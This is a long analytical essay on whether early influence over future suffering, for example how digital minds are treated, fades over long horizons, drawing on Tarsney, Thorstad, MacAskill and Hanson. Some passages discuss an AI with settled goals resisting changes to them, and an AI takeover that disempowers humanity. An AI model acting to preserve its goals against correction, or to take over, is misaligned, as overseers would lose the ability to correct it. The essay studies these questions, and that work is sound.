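# Does Early Influence on Future Suffering Wash Out Over Long Horizons?

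## What does it mean for early influence to wash out?

An action's influence washes out if its expected effect shrinks towards zero as the time horizon grows. Philosophers who write about the far future treat this as an objection to trying to improve conditions thousands or millions of years ahead, since later events will probably erase any difference people make now. The objection matters a lot for s-risks (suffering risks) because much of the work on them rests on the hope of shaping the first powerful AI systems and the institutions around those systems.

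An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni sorts these risks by cause: side effects of large projects, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and natural processes that nobody interrupts. The closest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming, which killed at least 10 billion land animals in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. A future case might involve digital minds. Suppose some software can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and a civilisation spread across many star systems runs astronomical numbers of such programs for labour or simulations. How those minds fare could depend on rules about their treatment, and developers and legislators may write the first such rules into early AI systems. One rule might forbid any system to create or copy a mind in severe distress.

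The case for working on that rule now rests on timing and stability. DiGiovanni argues that people alive today may set the starting conditions for AI that surpasses human abilities. An AI with settled final goals would have a reason to keep them, since it would judge any proposed change by its existing goals. The first AI able both to beat its competitors and to secure its own goals could then fix the direction of what follows. On this argument, early influence, meaning the difference that present actors make to the values and institutions that guide powerful AI systems and their successors, has unusual leverage. Changing one sentence in a governing document today might affect the future more than a whole political movement could later.

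### The objection, step by step

The washing-out objection accepts that present actors can make a difference at the start. It denies that the difference reaches the far future.

1. Present actors change the values of AI systems, or the institutions around them.
2. Over the following centuries other processes act on those values and institutions, with no tendency to preserve the change.
3. The expected difference between the world with the early action and the world without it therefore tends to zero.
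4. So the far-future benefit of the action is negligible, and its near-term effects have to justify it.

Four processes could do the work in the second step:

- Competition: rivalry pushes whoever holds power to drop commitments that cost them something, such as a ban on a profitable kind of digital labour.
- Value drift: copying errors, new experience and changes of generation alter values in ways the earlier holders would not have endorsed.
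- Reflection: later agents think harder, learn more and deliberately revise what they inherited.
- Selection: agents whose values help them gain resources or make copies of themselves come to hold most of the power, even if no single agent ever changes its mind.

The third step is easier to examine in symbols. Let V(t) be how good the world is at time t, a the early action, and b doing nothing. The expected difference is Δ(t) = E[V(t) | a] − E[V(t) | b], and the total benefit of the action is the sum of Δ(t) over all future times. Washing out means Δ(t) approaches zero as t grows.

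That alone does not establish the fourth step. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the hypothesis with a second condition, that the expected differences must also decay fast enough that near-future effects usually dominate the total. This condition is demanding. A difference that loses one per cent of its size every thousand years tends to zero, but over unlimited time it adds up to a hundred times what it contributed in the first thousand years. Christian Tarsney's model of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, quantifies the trade-off between decay and scale. Greaves and MacAskill accept the washing-out hypothesis for some decisions but reject it for the decision of how a society should spend its resources.

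The serious version of the claim that early influence washes out is about expected effects, meaning what an actor can reasonably expect given the evidence available when they choose. Greaves and MacAskill treat the claim that actual effects fade as false, because even a trivial act may alter which people meet and which children they have, so its consequences may continue for as long as there are people.

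### Three claims under one name

Writers on this subject often conflate three different reasons for thinking that early influence washes out. The rule about distressed minds illustrates all three. First, the rule might lapse, so that within two centuries digital minds live as if nobody had written it. Second, it might last a million years, but nobody today can tell whether it would help, because it could spare trillions of minds or drive the work to groups with no rules at all. Third, every surviving civilisation might eventually treat digital minds the same way, with or without an early rule.

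In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad discusses the fading of effects under the name "rapid diminution". Strictly, the term describes the shape of a probability distribution. Larger long-term impacts are usually less probable than smaller ones, and an option shows rapid diminution when the probabilities fall so quickly that large impacts add little to its expected value. Thorstad illustrates this with a bell curve centred on zero whose standard deviation is worth ten lives saved. The chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and the chance of an astronomical impact is too small to matter.

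Thorstad expects this shape because he thinks most actions leave no large, lasting mark. His evidence comes from economists who study the long-run effects of historical events. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas, even though the bombing had seemed likely to leave lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Apparent exceptions include the plough, which may have shaped norms about women's work, and the slave trade, which may have lowered social trust in the African regions it hit hardest. Thorstad notes that other researchers contest many of these findings, and that most of the events also had enormous immediate effects. The record is good evidence that economic shocks fade in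 societies of mortal humans, but weaker evidence about written rules that machines could copy exactly and enforce.

Thorstad reserves the phrase "washing out" for the problem of direction, meaning whether long-term effects will be good or bad. Large effects may well last, but the good and bad possibilities cancel on average because, in Thorstad's terms, the distribution of long-term impacts is nearly symmetric about zero. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into that founder's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and it is still hard to say whether the change was for better or worse.

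Two arguments support that near-symmetry. The first is that someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should start with no lean either way, and scarce evidence will not move them far from there. The second is that forecasts of the distant future are noisy, so a careful reasoner discounts them. Thorstad borrows a formula for the discount from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. If the forecast benefit is s, the reasonable estimate is k × s, where k = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance). When the noise variance is 99 times the prior variance, k is 0.01, and a forecast of a thousand lives saved shrinks to an expectation of ten. Thorstad adds that the few studies of forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead show mixed accuracy, that professional forecasters mostly decline to look centuries ahead, and that overall value depends on many quantities at once. Neither argument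 requires effects to fade, since a permanent effect with an unknown sign would still average out to almost nothing.

The last of the three claims is that all paths converge. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares this to gravity, which pulls any object that passes close enough to a planet into orbit or onto the surface, whatever its exact approach. In the extreme version, almost every civilisation that avoids extinction ends as the same sort of society. Moral discovery might cause this. Cultural evolution might too, but then the shared end point need not be good. The paper's counter-example is an immortal dictator with total power, who would face no evolutionary pressure and could ignore what is morally valuable or avoid learning it. This shows that convergence is not inevitable, but not how common it would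 be among less unusual civilisations. Whether reflective agents would converge on concern for suffering in particular is a separate question.

Convergence and fading both remove the present's influence over the far future, but they lead to different futures. If influence fades because values drift forever, each generation still has some power over the next few centuries, and the long-run outcome stays open. If every path converges on the same outcome, no generation ever has much say over it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) lists both possibilities alongside its own view that many features of society could stabilise for millions of years, in many different forms. It claims that AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do essentially all the cognitive work that humans can do) would make this feasible, but does not claim that it is likely.

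Writers use "wash out" in different senses. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), uses it for effects that fade over long horizons, which is close to what Thorstad means by rapid diminution. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, uses it more broadly, to include our inability to guess which actions will help people a billion years from now. From here on, this report uses "washing out" in MacAskill's sense, meaning that the expected effect shrinks because later processes erase the difference. Convergence is one way this can happen. "Cancellation" refers to Thorstad's problem, in which the effect may last but good and bad possibilities offset each other.

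Replies often confuse washing out with cancellation. Proof that an institution could preserve a rule for a million years would be a strong argument against washing out, but it wouldn't address cancellation. If anything, it would make choosing the wrong rule more serious.

### Persistent states, lock-in and path dependence

Persistence is how long an action keeps the world different from how it would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill describe a situation in which that would be a very long time. They picture history as a path through the space of all possible momentary states of the world. A persistent state is a region of that space that the world, once inside, can be expected not to leave for an extremely long time. Suppose there are at least two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither yet but may soon enter one. If someone can shift the odds between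 them, the benefit is roughly the change in probability, times the difference in value per year, times the expected number of years. If the world would stay long enough, a tiny change in probability can be worth a great deal.

Extinction is their clearest example, and another is a future controlled by a superintelligent AI. The AI would not age and could copy itself indefinitely, so its concern for the suffering of other minds, or its lack of concern, could last as long as civilisation.

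This arrangement also eases the problem of cancellation. DiGiovanni points out that an actor needs to forecast only as far as the fork, because each state is stable once reached. The actor must still know which state is more prone to s-risks, which DiGiovanni concedes may be very hard to judge. Gradual convergence towards a bad state may also be impossible to prevent.

Entering a persistent state is the simplest kind of lock-in, but the standard definition is broader. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so a feature is not open merely because a person doesn't know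 how it will turn out. For example, if a large share of those civilisations wrote protections for digital minds into their institutions before some date, and almost none changed course after it, the treatment of digital minds became locked in around that date.

The definition does not mention what people are able to change. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which is awkward when the agents in charge were built to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own version has the drawback of grouping a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions with a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

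MacAskill considers this the best available definition but still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests that no one can change course, but in some of the most important cases rulers could do so at any time and never will. Defining lock-in as a state that persists is also difficult, because it is hard to say how much can change before it counts as a different state. A society in a permanent cycle of boom and bust is locked in to something, although its condition keeps changing. And if either the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence arrived, its form of government might later change beyond recognition while the long-run outcome still depended on which of them had won. There is also no sharp line between a "significant" reduction in uncertainty and a modest one.

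MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence". Path dependence is the dependence of a later outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. For it to answer the washing-out objection, MacAskill requires three things of an effect:

- It could easily have failed to occur, had history gone another way.
- It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, which makes it comparable in persistence to extinction.
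- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even very far ahead.

Early influence washes out unless its effect is contingent, lasting and predictable. The effect is not contingent if all paths lead to the same outcome, and it is not predictable if nobody can tell in advance whether it will be good or bad. A rule about digital minds has to meet all three conditions, and evidence that it meets one is not evidence about the others.

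### Persistence skepticism and AI takeover

Some people who care about the far future think that every event short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation washes out, including world wars, global dictatorships and revolutions in moral values. Forethought's 2026 paper calls this view "persistence skepticism". The view seems to leave longtermists' usual priorities in place, since extinction is permanent.

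Altruistic priorities often follow "Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include both extinction and outcomes in which civilisation survives but permanently loses most of its potential, such as an inescapable totalitarian regime. A persistence skeptic believes that no such regime makes a lasting difference. Taken strictly, this view supports only a narrower rule, which the paper calls Max-PS, to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

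Under that rule, there is no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, which would itself have originated with humans. Calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, and the skeptic has ruled out judgements about the quality of a surviving civilisation. The deaths of everyone now alive would still be a catastrophe. The argument concerns only the further claim that the loss would extend over all later time. That claim is central to the long-term case for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

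A skeptic could reply that human-run futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI-run future, so this one event is an exception. MacAskill accepts that this may be true but argues that human-run futures still differ dramatically in value. A skeptic could also reply that an AI civilisation might contain no minds that feel anything, and so would be effectively empty. But early events would then have settled whether a surviving civilisation's minds can feel, which is itself a lasting feature. A skeptic who accepts this second exception has weak grounds for insisting that nothing done now could have a lasting effect on how such minds are treated.

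Even the value of preventing extinction depends partly on how good our replacements would be compared with us. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no other species on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. Preventing extinction would then mostly determine who occupies this region of space. Assuming the replacements would be about as good as us, MacAskill suggests that the value of preventing extinction might be some 75 per cent lower than it first appears. These are one philosopher's rough guesses, but the same reasoning would apply with quite different numbers.

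Thorstad uses the same phrase, persistence skepticism, for the milder view that most actions make no large and lasting difference, though some may. Thorstad's example of an exception is the Space Guard Survey, which mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre for some $70 million. It counts as an exception because human survival can last a very long time, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew that the option existed. Thorstad doubts that work on risks from AI does as well, because the evidence is thinner and the efforts can backfire. For example, effective altruists, donors and researchers who try to do the most good with their resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer, and many of them later concluded that the company had not been a strong advocate for safety. A rule about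 digital minds also lacks a record of successful long-range prediction to support it, so on Thorstad's view its supporters have to show, for that rule in particular, that it would last and that it would help.

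## How long must an effect last to matter?

No single number of years is long enough in every case. How long a rule about digital minds must last to matter depends on how large a difference it makes at first, how much suffering is at stake each year, and what else the actor could have done with the same effort. A large initial difference that fades within a thousand years can still be the best thing an actor could achieve, and a minute one can be nearly worthless even if it lasts a million years. Evidence that a rule would last is therefore only useful with some idea of how long it needs to last.

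### A world with two states

Suppose the world is always in one of two conditions. In the low-suffering state, institutions protect digital minds from severe distress, and in the high-suffering state they do not. Let a now stand for the chance, each century, that a low-suffering world switches to high suffering, and b for the chance that a high-suffering world switches back. If x(t) is the probability of low suffering in century t, then a century later

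x(t + 1) = (1 − a) × x(t) + b × (1 − x(t)) = b + (1 − a − b) × x(t).

The early action changes the world's starting state. Histories with and without the action follow the same equation, so subtracting one from the other removes the constant term b. Each century, the difference between them shrinks to (1 − a − b) times its previous value.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the factor is 0.7. A shift of one percentage point falls to 0.7 points after a century, 0.17 after five centuries and about 0.03 after ten. Both histories drift towards the same long-run chance of low suffering, b / (a + b), which is one in three. The sum of the differences over all future centuries is 0.01 / (a + b), or a thirtieth of a century. The action therefore adds about 3.3 years of low suffering in expectation, however long the future lasts.

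Influence still fades if only one of the states is permanent. If b = 0, no world ever leaves the high-suffering state. The factor rises to 0.8, and the one-point shift is still 0.11 points after ten centuries, but it keeps shrinking because every world eventually enters the high-suffering state. The action can only postpone that, by an expected five years. If low suffering is the permanent state instead, every world eventually reaches it, and early action can only make that happen sooner. Influence lasts when both states are hard to leave. If a and b are both zero, the shift never fades, and if both are one in ten thousand per century, half of it remains after roughly 350,000 years.

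An action might also change the switching chances. Permanently lowering a from 0.2 to 0.19 would raise the long-run chance of low suffering from 33.3 to 34.5 per cent, and that gain would not fade. But something would have to keep a at its new level, so we would still need to ask how long the action's effect on a lasts.

Influence can also survive constant change. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that the quality of a society's moral values wanders at random, equally likely to move one step up or down in each period. Moving the society from +2 to +3 then raises its expected position by one step at every later date, even though nothing keeps it at +3. In the two-state world, influence fades because both histories tend towards the same average. A random walk has this tendency only if the scale has a top and a bottom.

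### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways to donate $1 million. The first funds public health programmes in poor countries. Extrapolating from figures by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Tarsney estimates that this would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year of life in good health. The second funds work on existential risks, such as research on new pathogens, and Tarsney assumes that all its benefits come more than a thousand years from now.

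The calculation starts with a target state, in which the part of the universe we could reach contains an intelligent civilisation. The existential-risk grant raises the probability of that state a thousand years from now by p. To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its working time to that goal. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney intends this estimate to be very pessimistic, and cites another published estimate that implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷.

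Later events can nullify the intervention. A negative event destroys the civilisation, and a positive one produces a civilisation where there was none, for instance because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or because aliens arrive. After either, the state of the world no longer depends on whether the grant made a difference. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). This is the two-state model in continuous time, with r in place of a + b. The factor of 0.7 per century corresponds to a rate of about 0.0036 per year.

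The last factor is how much better each year is in the target state. In the steady-state version, humanity never settles other stars and keeps producing six billion life years of value annually, for at most 500 million years. The grant's expected value is p × v × ∫e^(−rt)dt, where v is the yearly value. Unless r is extremely small, this is close to p × v / r. Since p × v is 0.00012 life years per year, it would take 83 million years to accumulate the 10,000 life years expected from the health programmes. The grant therefore has the higher expected value only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since the annual chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed it.

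In the growth version, civilisation starts to spread a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star it reaches supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so the amount at stake keeps growing as the grant becomes less likely to still matter. Exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, but this takes longer when r is smaller. Because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, dividing r by ten can multiply the expected value by 10,000. The threshold for r rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

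The table gives Tarsney's results as multiples of the value of the health programmes.

| Nullifying events per year | Average wait for one | Steady state | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.19 | 449 billion |

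The thresholds also depend heavily on the other inputs. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the Solar System came to hold a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would be the better option in the steady state at any r below about 0.006 a year, so an effect lasting 170 years on average would be enough. In the growth version with one nullifying event every 100,000 years, 99 per cent of the grant's value arrives within about a million years, so the argument doesn't need effects that last for billions of years. Tarsney takes this as some reason to plan on a scale of thousands or millions of years.

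### From survival to suffering

These thresholds don't carry over to suffering because Tarsney's worked case concerns survival, but his model is more general. The speed of settlement and the density of stars stay the same whatever the goal, while p, r and the yearly stakes need new estimates. For the rule about digital minds, the target state might be a world in which somebody enforces the rule. Repeal would then be a negative nullifying event, and later adoption by others would be a positive one. If the rule lasts 10,000 years but others would have introduced it 200 years later anyway, the early action has contributed only 200 years.

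In the steady-state version, the highest r at which an intervention still matches the best alternative is p times the yearly stakes, divided by the value of that alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $1 million raises the chance that the rule is in force a thousand years from now by one in a billion, and that the rule would prevent ten billion life years of severe suffering annually. The grant then prevents an expected ten life years of suffering per year. If the best near-term use of the money would prevent 10,000 life years in total, the grant's effect must last 1,000 years on average to match it. With a p a thousand times smaller, the effect would have to last a million years. Nobody has measured these inputs, so a confident statement about how long such a rule must last mostly reflects a guess about p.

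Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of values and institutions than for survival, because later people can undo such a reform fairly easily, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. If so, a fixed sum may do more good in expectation when spent on existential risk than on such reforms. Tarsney offers this as an intuition, though. Several of the reforms the paper mentions, such as an independent judiciary, depend on people to run them, and a rule that machines copied and enforced might have a much lower r.

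A high r can also reflect ignorance. Good institutions might last for ages if they were strong enough to resist a passing tyrant and flexible enough to adapt, but today's reformers may not know which arrangements would achieve this. Tarsney finds this explanation more plausible than the claim that nothing anyone could do would last. Tarsney argues that an all-knowing agent with ordinary human strength could write a book of instructions and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade the right people to follow them. If a lack of knowledge limits persistence, research could lower r for later attempts.

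Tarsney also raises the possibility that civilisation survives but cycles or wanders between good and bad institutions, so that saving it has an expected value close to zero. Tarsney doubts this because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. Such changes would be a problem for work on s-risks even without that balance. If the treatment of digital minds switches back and forth every few centuries, early influence over it fades, even if the civilisation and its capacity to cause suffering last for a billion years.

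### When the fading rate is uncertain

In practice nobody knows the fading rate, which the calculations so far have treated as known, and this uncertainty changes the results a great deal. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the effect of an early rule would have a half-life of 100 years, and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to its lasting a million years. An effect with a 100-year half-life lasts 100 / ln 2, or about 144 years, on average. The expected duration is therefore 0.99 × 144 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or roughly 10,143 years, and 98.6 per cent of that total comes from the 1 per cent chance that the effect lasts a million years.

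The expected duration has to be an average of the durations under each hypothesis, because the two hypotheses describe different worlds. Averaging the fading rates first and then working out the duration wrongly gives only 146 years. If the rule were still making a difference after 1,000 years, an observer who started with these credences should raise the probability of the long-lasting hypothesis from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, because an effect with a 100-year half-life would probably have vanished by then. An unknown constant rate therefore acts like a rate that falls as the horizon grows.

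The same reasoning reverses the result of Tarsney's comparison. Tarsney suggests that it would be overconfident to give interstellar settlement less than a one in a thousand chance or, if settlement happens, to give less than a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million per year or lower. If both probabilities are one in a thousand, the existential-risk grant is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes, even with p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

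Fading need not be exponential. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist whose predictions get noisier the further ahead they reach. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* compares forecasts with the results of randomised trials. The noise in those forecasts grew gradually and roughly linearly over 20 years, although the data could not easily have revealed a curve. If the variance of the noise kept growing linearly and matched the prior variance after 20 years, then by the discount formula that Thorstad borrows from Gabaix and Laibson, a forecast would keep half its weight at 20 years and about 2 per cent at 1,000 years. A weight that halved every 20 years would fall below one part in a million billion by year 1,000. Twenty years of data can't show which curve holds over a thousand years, and this kind of noise is relevant to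 cancellation more than to fading.

### Is a small credence enough?

The argument now depends on the 1 per cent figure, so that figure needs support. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) examines a similar number from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had argued that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. Sittler points out that a billion years is ten million centuries, and that a risk of only one in a million per century would make survival for that long virtually impossible. Since 1 per cent can look cautious or reckless depending on how the question is framed, we need to consider where the risks come from to judge it.

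Sittler describes two possibilities. If a few causes produce most of the risk, then surviving for a long time is good evidence that those causes are gone, and the risk falls. If history is more like drawing new technologies from a bottomless urn, each draw carries a fresh risk however many earlier ones went well. Even if the draws eventually stopped, 500 independent technologies that each carried a 1 per cent risk would leave less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. Either possibility could apply to a rule about digital minds. Perhaps only a few things, such as a coup or a rival power, could overturn the rule, and a society could deal with them once. Or perhaps each new kind of mind creates another occasion to drop or reinterpret it.

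Reducing extinction risk now can lengthen the expected future much more if the risk later falls than if it stays constant. Sittler credits Toby Ord with showing that, if the risk stays constant, halving this century's risk adds only half a century to civilisation's expected duration, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is lower, the expected future is longer but there is less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the risk is instead 10 per cent per century for ten centuries and 0.1 per cent after that, the same halving adds 19.5 centuries. A credence in very long persistence is therefore largely a credence that the risk will fall, and the evidence for it has to be a mechanism that would cause that fall. Open-mindedness can justify a credence above zero, but it can't determine whether that credence should be 1 per cent or one in a million.

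In the example with the 100-year half-life, those two figures lead to different conclusions. At a credence of one in a million, the long-lasting hypothesis adds only one year to an expected duration of about 145. It supplies half the total once the credence reaches about one in 6,900. If we also consider still longer durations, the expectation depends on how quickly the credence falls as duration grows. If the chance of lasting at least T years falls in proportion to 1/T, each tenfold increase in duration adds as much to the expectation as the one before. If it falls by a factor of a hundred for every tenfold increase, the very long durations add very little, which is Thorstad's rapid diminution applied to time.

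Even when a credence is well supported, acting on tiny probabilities of vast effects is worrying. Under pure expected-value reasoning, a minute chance of an enormous benefit is better than a certain and substantial one if the enormous benefit is big enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many think the reasoning has gone wrong by that point. Tarsney proposes a rough test, which is to remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little probability at a time, and see how much probability must be removed before the ranking changes. With pessimistic inputs, the advantage of the existential-risk grant could depend on outcomes with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic inputs, that figure rises to perhaps 10⁻⁸.

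There is no agreed way to avoid fanaticism. In earlier work Tarsney defended a rule that sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities, depending on how uncertain they are about the value of everything they can't affect. Tarsney thinks that in a choice like the one between the two grants, this rule probably still favours the existential risk grant, but calls the case borderline. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, reports MacAskill's reply from *What We Owe the Future* that some of the relevant probabilities are higher than the chance of a house fire, which people sensibly insure against. Jakob accepts this but says that good data are hard to get on scenarios with a probability of 1 to 5 per cent and a hundred times the usual impact, which can dominate the estimate.

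The objection to tiny probabilities applies mainly to p, the chance that a particular actor makes the difference. A 1 per cent credence that effects can last a million years is not tiny, and it is the same for everyone who shares the evidence. Multiplying it by a donor's one-in-a-billion chance of changing the rule gives 10⁻¹¹, and a donor who distrusts such small probabilities has a reason to spend the money elsewhere. A legislature or an AI developer about to write the rule could have a far larger p. The product may then be no smaller than the risks governments routinely plan for, and the evidence about persistence becomes the main issue.

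### Choosing which persistent state the world enters

DiGiovanni's answer for s-risks is to influence which persistent state the world enters. This gives a specific basis for the credence in long persistence, and an actor needs to forecast only as far as the point where the world enters one state or another. For example, DiGiovanni suggests avoiding training AI systems with goals that would motivate them to create suffering on a cosmic scale. DiGiovanni is wary of making small improvements now and hoping that they compound, because unforeseeable events might stop the compounding or turn it into harm.

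The two-state model shows how much such a strategy could gain. Suppose the world will soon enter either a low-suffering or a high-suffering state and then stay there for a million years. Raising the chance of the low-suffering state by one percentage point adds an expected 10,000 years of low suffering, compared with 3.3 years when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Early influence still fades as usual until the world enters one of these states, so the gain also depends on how fast the influence fades relative to how soon lock-in happens.

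DiGiovanni admits that it is hard to tell which state is more prone to s-risks, and this difficulty can undo much of that gain. Suppose someone picks the better state with probability q, and a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. Only a fraction 2q − 1 of the benefit then remains. At q = 0.55 the 10,000 years shrink to 1,000, and at q = 0.5 nothing is left, however permanent the states are. The obvious ways to sort futures may not raise q by much. For example, DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI systems with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. A future in which people keep control of AI is not necessarily the one with less suffering, since some of those people might be cruel or indifferent.

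DiGiovanni also discusses a more cautious strategy: leave the choice to later generations, who will know more about the dangers, and put them in a good position to act. A norm against risking immense suffering might help, though the actor still has to judge whether it would help those generations or get in their way. The fading rate matters again, because the norm has to survive until they need it.

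## Would competition erase early values?

Competition could erase a norm against causing suffering even if nobody who held the norm ever gave it up. Suppose half of all AI systems refuse to run minds in severe distress, and refusing slightly slows their growth. Even if they keep their values, copy them without error and never lose a war, they end up with almost none of the world's resources, because small differences in growth compound.

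### How a small handicap compounds

Suppose that the agents who hold some value, such as concern for suffering, own resources H, and that their rivals own resources R. The rivals' resources grow at a rate g per year and the holders' at g − s, so s is the yearly handicap that comes with the value. After t years

H(t) / R(t) = H(0) / R(0) × e^(−st).

The ratio H / R gives the odds that a holder rather than a rival owns any given resource. The common growth rate g cancels out, so a boom or slump that affects everyone equally doesn't change the odds. Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. In this equation, the yearly change in a group's share x is x × (f − f̄), where f is the group's growth rate and f̄ is the average for the whole population. With two groups, this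 becomes −s × x × (1 − x), and solving it gives the same exponential fall in the odds.

If the holders start with half of everything, their odds start at one. With a handicap of 1 per cent a year, the odds fall to e^(−5), or 0.0067, after 500 years, and the holders' share is under 0.7 per cent. The table shows how their share changes with smaller handicaps.

| Yearly handicap | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
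|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.7% | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 48% | 38% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 48.8% | 27% | effectively zero |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 50% | 49.8% | 27% |

Reducing the handicap from 1 per cent a year to 0.01 per cent makes the concern last a hundred times as long, so its holders take about 46,000 years to fall below a 1 per cent share instead of 460. But after a million years their odds are e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. To keep a 1 per cent share for that long, they would need a handicap of less than 0.0005 per cent a year.

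Early action might raise the holders' starting share from 50 to 60 per cent. That multiplies their odds by 1.5 and delays each later stage of their decline by ln(1.5) / s, which is 41 years at a 1 per cent handicap and about 4,100 years at 0.01 per cent. Over all later time, the total gain equals 22 years of complete control in the first case and 2,200 years in the second. Halving the 1 per cent handicap while keeping the starting share at 50 per cent would add 69 years. Reducing a value's competitive handicap can therefore increase its long-run influence more than recruiting new adherents.

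The holders of early values can control a shrinking share of resources even as their total grows. If rivals' resources grow at 3 per cent a year and holders' at 2 per cent, compounded continuously, the holders' resources multiply about 22,000-fold in 500 years while their rivals' multiply more than three million-fold. Such a world could end up with many more protected minds than it started with, and vastly more unprotected ones. Once there are no new resources to find, any further gain for one side is a loss for the other.

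The formula also assumes a constant handicap, which is a strong assumption over a million years. When growth rates vary, the long-run average determines the outcome. In one of Crawford's simulations, far-sighted altruists start with 5 per cent of the population and always spread at a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. One fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but each averages only about 0.9, so the altruists come to outnumber them.

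### Has any generation chosen its future?

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will change the mix of values however well each agent protects its own. Agents who are content to pursue their current values must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of later behaviour. Hanson applies this to artificial descendants as well as biological ones. An AI system that copied its goals perfectly would preserve those goals in its own lineage, but other lineages could still multiply faster.

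Hanson argues that political control wouldn't end selection. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at gaining influence over it. Under an autocrat, selection would favour those who won the autocrat's approval. Hanson sees no escape except stopping evolution or slowing it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks this isn't worth it, because a static civilisation might slowly rot, and because the arrangement would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens.

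Hanson's essay also predicts that selection will produce descendants who explicitly know that they value having more descendants. Hanson has since partly withdrawn this prediction. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose stated values serve mainly to make a good impression. Some hidden part of an agent might pursue reproduction while the conscious mind professes nicer values. The revision doesn't change the claim about the mix of values, but it means that later agents could profess concern for suffering long after that concern had stopped guiding their decisions.

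Some historical evidence supports the idea that competition, more than choice, has shaped how people live. In short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. Garfinkel argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or values drift substantially at random, but acknowledges that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence.

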